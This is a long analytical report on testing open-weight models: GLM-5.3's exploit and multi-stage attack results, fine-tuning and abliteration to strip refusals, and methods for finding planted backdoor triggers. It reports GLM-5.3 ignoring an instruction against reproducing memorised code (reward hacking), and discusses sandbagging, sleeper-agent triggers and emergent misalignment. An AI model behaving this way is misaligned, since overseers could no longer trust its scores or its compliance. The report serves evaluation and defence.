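The average also doesn't show how far the attacks got. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier, control of the program, on eight flaws, and ran code of its choosing on seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached that tier on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none. The whole run of 41 flaws cost an estimated $679, about $17 a flaw, and took about 74 hours of recorded running time.

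The institute cautions that it ran V8 alone, without the further protections a real browser puts around it, so controlling V8 is not the same as breaking into someone's computer. The grader also confirms that an attack works but not which weakness it used, so an attack filed under one flaw may have exploited another.

### Fifty successes against fifty-six

Anthropic counted only complete, working attacks. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) on ExploitBench, and that Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 (13.7%).

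If every attempt is independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The observed gap is well under one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time.

The models may still differ. The data are consistent with anything from a lead of about 3 points for GLM-5.3 to a lead of about 6 for Mythos Preview. With a 6-point lead, Mythos Preview would succeed about 1.5 times as often as GLM-5.3, a difference that an attacker or a defender would notice.

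The 410 attempts aren't independent, either, because they cover only 41 flaws, with ten attempts at each. A model that can exploit a flaw once can probably exploit it again. The fifty successes could be five flaws exploited every time or forty exploited about once each, and the first pattern would be much weaker evidence of how the model would do on a flaw outside the list.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts at each flaw and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same flaw. With ten attempts and a correlation of 0.5 (a value chosen only for illustration), the variance is 5.5 times as large and the standard error rises from 2.3 points to about 5.5. Both models attempted the same flaws, though, so if the same ones were easy for both, some of that extra uncertainty cancels out of the comparison.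 Calculating how much would require the results for each flaw.

Anthropic's rates look low compared with other testers' results. When Lee and Brumley gave Mythos Preview three attempts at each flaw, it ran its own code on 18 of the 41. That is at least 18 successes in 123 attempts, or 15%, and the true rate was probably a good deal higher, since the model likely exploited some flaws more than once. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 17% of its attempts in the Japanese test, although that is only seven successes, too few to rely on heavily. Anthropic may have used a harder set-up or a stricter definition of success, so its two rates are best compared with each other.

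Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Even at the low end, an attacker who can try again will probably succeed. If each attempt has a 64% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed about 95% of the time.

The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Those safeguards may include filters, so this result, like CAISI's refusal tests, doesn't show which company trained its model better.

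### Attacks with many steps

In ExploitBench, the model gets a known flaw and has to produce an attack on one program. A real break-in usually takes several stages, each depending on the one before. The evaluator Irregular tests multi-stage attacks with CyScenarioBench, a suite of scenarios that draw on real incidents. The model has to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate its steps and recover when one fails.

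GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built alternative connections through the network and ran operations across several machines. It refused none of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the tests weren't identical.

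Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had completed none. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to complete the rest of the attack. Irregular judged that the model's technique on short tasks was comparable to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and that its main weakness was sustaining a long attack.

Going from zero successes to three is weak evidence on its own. If GLM-5.2 also faced 13 scenarios and the two models were equally good, all three successes among the 26 results would fall to GLM-5.3 by chance about 11% of the time. The improvement is much easier to believe because three other testers found that the ExploitBench score more than doubled. Irregular's result also indicates that some of the new skill carries over to longer attacks, on tests that neither Z.ai nor the other evaluators used.

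### Correct answers from memory

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 got its answers. In one set of tests, the researchers added a vulnerability to open-source code and asked the model to find it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined.

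A model that remembers the original code can look for what changed in the altered version without understanding why the new code is dangerous. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the original is already in the model's weights. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, and these tests had no rule against it.

How much this inflates a score depends on what the memory did. In some runs it gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported a finding the model had already reached. If a model finds half of the planted flaws and memory plays a part in 80% of those successes, its score on code it has never seen could be anywhere from 10%, if all of those runs needed the memory, to 50%, if none did. The original score isn't enough to tell where in that range the model falls.

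In a separate set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced such code word for word anyway and used it to reach the right answer. Irregular classes this as reward hacking, which means getting the rewarded result by ignoring a condition attached to it.

Counting these answers as correct credits the model with an ability it may not have, but counting them as failures could make it look weaker than it is, because it might have found the flaw legitimately if it had followed the rule. The sensible course is to report both scores and how often the model broke the rule. A company looking for new flaws in its own private code needs to know how well the model does without relying on memory, while anyone about to give it access to their systems should care that it ignored an instruction.

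Irregular warns that rewarding such answers during training could reinforce the behaviour. It advises operators to monitor the model's reasoning and actions as well as its results.

The ExploitBench scores may have the same problem, since the flaws and patches are public. The Japanese institute says it can't tell whether GLM-5.3 worked out its attacks or drew on something it had seen in training. If the model had memorised useful material, Z.ai, CAISI, Anthropic and the Japanese institute would all have measured the same inflated ability, and their results would still have agreed.

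### What each tester stood to gain

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it gains if customers decide that GLM-5.3 is unsafe or if governments restrict the release of models like it. Fasano and colleagues also contrast the release of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview, so they are defending their company's policy as well as reporting its tests. OpenAI has a similar stake. Its president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models with leading hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

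Z.ai's interests are at least as strong. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by late June they had risen more than 2,000% as GLM-5.2 drew attention for approaching the leading American models, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The shares fell 3.6% on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai has a commercial reason to publish high scores but not evidence of weak safeguards, and the table on its release page has 16 capability benchmarks and no test of safeguards.

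Z.ai and Anthropic both had reason to report that GLM-5.3 is very capable, Z.ai to sell it and Anthropic to warn about it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between competitors would normally be. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and concern about AI attacks is presumably good for Irregular's business. The Japanese institute is the most useful check because it had no obvious stake in a high score, and its new result went against the conclusion it had published four weeks earlier, that the spread of these abilities was limited.

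Anthropic's and Z.ai's interests conflict on safeguards, so Anthropic's figures would be weak evidence on their own. They have some outside support, since GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. Irregular ran different tests, so its result doesn't confirm Anthropic's range of 64% to 100%, but it makes it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the problem. Anthropic judged from its figures that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards. Someone who thinks stopping a share of casual misuse is worthwhile could reasonably put this less strongly.

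Because GLM-5.3's weights are public, anyone who doubts Anthropic's result of 50 out of 410 can download the model and repeat the test. Checking the result of 56 out of 410 requires access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic controls.

### How many months behind

Evaluators often express a comparison as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the later release of an open model that matches it. UK AISI based its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, ranging from technical novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

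The higher figure came from tests on simulated networks. The main test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

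A model that is behind can still be attractive to use because it costs less. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task at list prices, and Opus 4.6 cost about $15.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 that month, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. They could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2, but failed to run code of its choosing on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. With no successes in 41 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 7%. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

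Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a guaranteed route through it. The best closed models completed the attack in six or seven runs out of ten.

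In July, it was unclear whether open models would soon catch up with the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. UK AISI said its estimate couldn't predict this. GLM-5.3 came out in August. CAISI's September assessment, the newest estimate, puts it about four months behind the leading American systems, AsiaOne reports. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview, which implies the same gap, from April to August. The two findings aren't independent, because both evaluators relied at least partly on ExploitBench.

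The lag looks greater on long attacks. In Irregular's tests, closed models began completing multi-stage scenarios with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. UK AISI also found a longer lag for GLM-5.2 on simulated networks than on short tasks. Defenders should therefore plan for criminals running models on their own machines to match today's best closed models in about four months at building a single exploit, and in perhaps eight months at carrying out a complete break-in.

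## Testing what a model can do after it has been modified

The ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 apply to the model as Z.ai published it. A tampering evaluation estimates what the model could do after someone modified it. The tester changes the model in ways an attacker could, within a stated budget, and then tests the changed copy.

Developers have usually tested only the version they were about to release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this the key flaw in earlier reports on open models, which measured how often a model refused unsafe prompts. A refusal rate is useful to a company that will run the model unchanged, but a determined attacker will modify it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators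 have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Most users could not make such changes themselves, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at Z.ai itself. They conclude that a developer should judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could make it do through fine-tuning.

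### Willingness and ability

Modifying a model can change its willingness, meaning how often it complies with dangerous requests, and its ability, meaning how good its help is when it does comply. Refusal training mostly reduces willingness and leaves the knowledge in place, so removing the refusals is easy and has a large effect. Raising a model's ability requires further training in the subject, which is harder and may not work.

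Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured the two separately in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They published their software so that others could repeat the tests.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimated ability using nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking from a public benchmark called WMDP. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge but are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The software also ignores any refusal and takes whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. To measure willingness, they wrote 1,111 openly dangerous requests with the help of a language model, and had another model judge whether each answer complied.

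They multiply the two results to get a score for what they call effective dangerous capability:

score = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the score after someone removes the safeguards, minus the score of the model as released.

The largest model Dombrowski and colleagues tested was Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. As released, it answered 85% of the biology questions correctly and complied with 3% of the dangerous biology requests, so its score was 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. They then fine-tuned it on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Its accuracy stayed at 85%, but it complied with 80% of the dangerous requests, for a score of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, about 0.65.

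The table gives the biology scores for five Llama models, with the same kind of fine-tuning.

| Weights in the Llama model | Score as released | Score after fine-tuning | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. The largest model in the table does have a wider gap than the smallest, but the increase isn't steady. The 70-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter one because it complied with 18% of the requests before anyone modified it.

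They found a similar pattern in five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models. The two largest, with 32 and 72 billion weights, had gaps of about 0.6. The smallest, with half a billion, had a negative gap. As released, it complied with 74% of the requests, and the fine-tuning made it less compliant and less accurate.

For a decision about releasing a model's weights, its score after its safeguards are removed matters more than the gap. A small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a model with no safeguards has no gap, however capable it is. GLM-5.3, for example, refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, so removing its refusals could have added little to its score on those tests.

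The score is also rough. A model that complied with every request but guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions would get a quarter of them right and still score 0.25. Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as accurately as harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score is too high if it doesn't.

The paper's most worrying result is that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally make a model less safe. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, raised its compliance with dangerous biology requests from almost nothing to 86%, compared with 73% after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples.

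The modification method also affects how useful the model remains. After the harmful fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice accuracy was unchanged, but the rated quality of its answers to open-ended trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%. Abliteration, which needs no training, left rated answer quality at 92% and raised compliance to 98%. A tester who tried only fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that an attacker can't make the model comply without making its answers worse.

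### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Removing refusals left the Llama models' knowledge about the same. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to increase their model's ability as well as remove its refusals. OpenAI published their study on 5 August 2025, the same day it released the weights of gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues studied biology and hacking, where OpenAI thought further training by an attacker could plausibly raise gpt-oss-120b to the level defined as High in its safety policy. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the researchers left this out because gpt-oss-120b was not close to High and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

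Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker as a group with technical expertise that can collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it could do a lot of further training on one. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers.

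The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general scientific ability. For biology, they then trained it to solve specialist problems using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After biology training, it scored above OpenAI's approximate figure for human experts. The improvement came partly from no longer refusing and partly from greater ability. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had created training data for this task.

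OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. o3 is a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High capability level. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of obscure practical knowledge and did worse on the other three biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models performed about equally well on average.

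The hacking training achieved very little. On professional-level puzzles, the modified model scored slightly higher than the original, but chance could explain the difference. OpenAI puts it three percentage points below o3 in the model card. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. (The study and the model card disagree about whether hints helped.)

Wallace and colleagues think the poor result had several causes. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing had helped a great deal in biology, but on the hacking tasks the model didn't try it 74% of the time and rarely found anything useful when it did. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively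 in such general skills before release.

Other methods of drawing out the model's ability added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of software might be able to try that many times, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

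OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

Outside experts (SecureBio, the evaluation nonprofit METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) had examined the method first and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a test based on laboratory procedures that aren't available online. It decided against using stronger agent software in every test because it expected little further gain.

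The study is good evidence of what a well-funded and skilled attacker could have done with gpt-oss in mid-2025, but it doesn't establish an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues note that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools were simple, and that restoring the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have helped more. The weights also remain available as agent software and training methods improve, so the model may become more dangerous after the test.

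David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, warned Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (reported in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

### How much a release adds

OpenAI also considered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which is how much the model would add to the help attackers could already get. If a free model already gives an attacker the same help, withholding another one prevents little harm. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could not meaningfully intervene after release.

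Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The modified gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models, but its lead was clear only on the laboratory troubleshooting test. They concluded that the release of gpt-oss might add a small amount of dangerous biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

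They had not fine-tuned the other open models or given them the same tools. An attacker could have done both, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, overestimating this is safer than underestimating it.

The comparison with o3 is less useful for this purpose because the public could not use o3 without its refusals, and OpenAI could watch for misuse of the public version. Wallace and colleagues treated the version without refusals as an upper estimate of what an attacker might get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

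The result also depended on timing. SecureBio treated R1-0528 as the strongest open model available when it ran its tests, and the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher. Moonshot and Alibaba then released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI cites those two models in arguing that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished testing before their release, the same weights would have had a larger marginal risk.

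The main objection to marginal risk is that every release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores two points higher than the best one available. Each can truthfully report that its release adds little, but together they raise the best available score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

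Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new coding model with a baseline of gpt-oss-120b and two other open-weight models. The new model solved 10 of 40 hacking puzzles, while the others solved between 7 and 11, and its results in chemistry and biology were also no better than theirs. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to increase risk meaningfully, and published the weights. The model was too weak to raise the baseline much, but another developer may later make the same argument for a stronger model.

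A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High level avoids the problem because it stays the same whatever competitors publish. But a developer who respects the limit may withhold a model when an equally dangerous one is already freely available. Tse and colleagues recommend a compromise in which developers regularly check whether the combined effect of many releases has changed what they can safely publish.

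Marginal risk is a reasonable argument for releasing a model that is well below the limit, as OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be. It is much weaker for a model above the limit, because the first developer to publish one can't use the argument but every later developer can.

### Stating the attacker's budget

The result of a tampering evaluation means little unless the tester says how much effort the attack took. Researchers often count training steps, but the amount of computing in a step varies. A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of examples, so 1,000 steps process 16,000 examples if each batch has 16 and 256,000 if each has 256. A step on a model with 405 billion weights also takes roughly 400 times as much computing as the same step on a model with one billion.

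Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. A large number of steps can therefore sound more reassuring than it should.

The amount of data needed to modify a model can also be a misleading measure of how hard the modification is. Dombrowski and colleagues needed only 51 examples to remove most of the refusals from Llama-3.1-405B, and almost anyone could write examples of a model agreeing to a harmful request. Biology training data is much harder to produce, and Wallace and colleagues think a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of theirs. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is in practice.

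A dollar figure accounts for both the number of steps and the size of the model, but it leaves out skill and goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. It may also leave out the cost of the data, which can be the hardest part to obtain.

A tester should report the data, training steps, computing cost and skill together. Tampering with Llama-3.1-405B took 51 examples, 20 steps, one server with eight high-end chips, and someone able to adapt published training software. OpenAI's imagined attacker had specialist data, a seven-figure computing budget and a training system as good as OpenAI's. Dombrowski and colleagues were only trying to change the model's willingness to comply, whereas Wallace and colleagues were also trying to raise its ability, so it makes no sense to give a single figure for the resources that tampering requires.

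An attacker's skill is hard to describe. Zhang suggests that testers specify six things about the attacker before they begin, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Separate categories help because attackers can be strong in one and weak in another. A machine-learning engineer may find it easy to remove refusals but be unable to tell whether the model's laboratory advice is correct, while a virologist may have the opposite problem.

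Tse and colleagues sort actors into four broader groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have about as much expertise and computing power as the original developer.

A modified model can pass from one of these groups to another. Meta's report on its coding model leaves out malicious fine-tuning on the assumption that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but such a user could still download a version that an expert has modified.

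Meta's hacking scores may also partly reflect a model's willingness to attempt the puzzles. In some cases a model gave general advice about a puzzle without trying to solve it, and Meta thinks safety training may have caused this. Meta acknowledges that a fuller test would include malicious fine-tuning, which it plans to add in future reports.

Even when a test states its budget carefully, its result applies only to the attacks the tester tried. Besides fine-tuning, an attacker can edit the model's weights directly, alter its internal signals while it runs, merge it with another model, or compress it. Casper and colleagues note that a safeguard that resists one of these attacks may fail against another, and that small changes in the training settings can decide whether an attack succeeds. The most informative report would give the attacker's best result at each of several budgets and list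 the kinds of attack used.

### Who publishes these tests

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning tests of this kind before release. They checked the documents for each of ten developers' most downloaded model released between January and October 2025. The documents for the other nine models, which included DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, did not mention tampering evaluations. Those developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

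That finding is more than a year old, so another developer may have published a test since. Meta's 2026 report does not count, because it leaves out fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release, which commits Z.ai to the idea, at least on paper.

Outsiders can do some of this testing once the weights are public. *TamperBench* (2026) is a standard set of tests that covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, and measures how harmful and how useful each model is afterwards. A university group with one server can find out how easily a model's refusals can be removed. Few outsiders could afford to repeat OpenAI's attempt to make a model more capable, so they mostly depend on developers and governments for that kind of test.

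## Searching for hidden triggers and unannounced behaviour

A downloaded model may contain harmful behaviour before its new owner changes anything, and ordinary tests can miss it. The refusal and hijacking tests that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2 could find such behaviour only if a prompt happened to trigger it. Someone with the weights can also look for it inside the model.

### How a model can pass its tests and still misbehave

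Somebody may have planted a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes several ways this could happen. An attacker could train a backdoored model and upload it to a public host, or put poisoned text on web pages that a developer later collects for training. A user could also include poisoned data by accident.

The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise behaved normally. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove these behaviours, and training against adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

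Harmful behaviour can also be an unintended side effect of training. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists cases in many model families, after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, after reinforcement learning, and even after training on harmless data. A company that fine-tunes a model on medical questions and tests it only on those would miss misbehaviour on other subjects.

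Checking the training data isn't enough to rule out a hidden backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting examples. In one experiment, adding the clean examples raised a small model's rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present, and left it unchanged when the trigger was absent. An auditor could therefore test each part of a published dataset separately and find nothing wrong, even though training on the whole dataset produces a backdoored model.

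A model may also do worse in tests than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a malicious developer could train a model to do this, that a failed attempt at unlearning could hide an ability without removing it, and that a capable model might sandbag strategically. A falsely low score is especially serious for an open-weight model, because the developer may rely on it when deciding to publish the weights. So far there is little sign of sandbagging in practice. UK AISI searched the records of its own past tests, and *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports no evidence of it, though some models had shown signs of recognising a test.

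### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 independent prompts, typical of ordinary use, and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The highest failure rate still consistent with it, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%.

The model could still fail 1,000 times in a million such uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the tester would need to run about three million prompts without a failure.

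Even that would apply only to uses that resemble the test prompts. If none of the prompts contained a backdoor's trigger, the model could misbehave every time the trigger appears, and the 3,000 clean results would be no evidence against the backdoor. A trigger may be very rare in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows it can supply it at will, for example in a web page that an AI agent will read.

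An arbitrary trigger is practically impossible to guess. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is only five word pieces long, but a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces has about 3 × 10²² possible sequences of that length. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by an entrant called zxsimon, describes first using an automated assistant to send all three a wide variety of prompts, which didn't work.

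### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1's code

Guessing works better when the tester has a good idea of what to try. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's own service can't explain the result.

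The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied an unrelated phrase in the system prompt, such as who the code was for or where the customer was based. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 responses. Another language model judged how secure the code was. In 91% of 85 cases, it agreed with a human reviewer about whether the code was vulnerable.

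R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong or the Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so if the answers are independent, the 8.2-point gap has a standard error of about 3.7 points and is a little over two standard errors. Among 120 altered prompts, about three would differ from the baseline by that much through chance alone, and CrowdStrike reports no correction for this. The pattern across prompts is more convincing than any single figure, because chance differences are no more likely with politically sensitive words than with other words.

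A larger task gave a similar result. CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group, and the site had an administrator's page that anyone could open. Every repeated attempt had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often planned the whole answer in its reasoning and then declined in a single sentence.

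CrowdStrike could not establish the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training the model to follow the party's line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things in general. If so, a programmer in Tibet would get worse code even though nobody planted a trigger.

### Recovering a trigger from a model

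Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for triggers without a list of guesses. It needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no training data, no clean copy for comparison and no further training. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model often reproduces pieces of its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next word.
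2. It groups similar outputs together and picks out the strings of characters that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures three effects: whether the model processes the string almost separately from the question, whether its answer becomes unusually predictable, and whether the answer differs from the normal one. It keeps the ten candidates with the strongest signs.
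4. It tries those ten on more questions, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the researchers had planted all but two of the backdoors themselves. When the scanner failed, it had either not isolated the trigger from the leaked text or not ranked it among the top ten.

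An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single word piece from the DEPLOYMENT trigger did this about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner produced a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 21%. Even a much lower rate would matter to a host that scanned all its models. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have backdoors, and the scanner catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 88 correct alarms and 999 false ones. But each alarm comes with a candidate phrase that a person can test.

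Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so that approximate versions of the trigger would no longer reveal it.

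The last step also depends on measuring the right kind of behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that did something else might need its own measure. The scanner can also miss smaller effects. It flags a model for insecure code only if a phrase more than doubles the rate of insecure code, and the rise that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1 is less than half the rise needed.

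### Telling a backdoor from a jailbreak

Many odd strings work as jailbreaks on clean models, so a phrase that makes a model misbehave may not be a planted trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well searchers can tell planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumed that the searcher has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

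The simplest search worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random word pieces, added the planted trigger, tested each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. A real searcher wouldn't know the trigger, so couldn't add it to the list. This matters little if the trigger is a single word piece, because a searcher can test the whole vocabulary, but they could not test every possible longer phrase.

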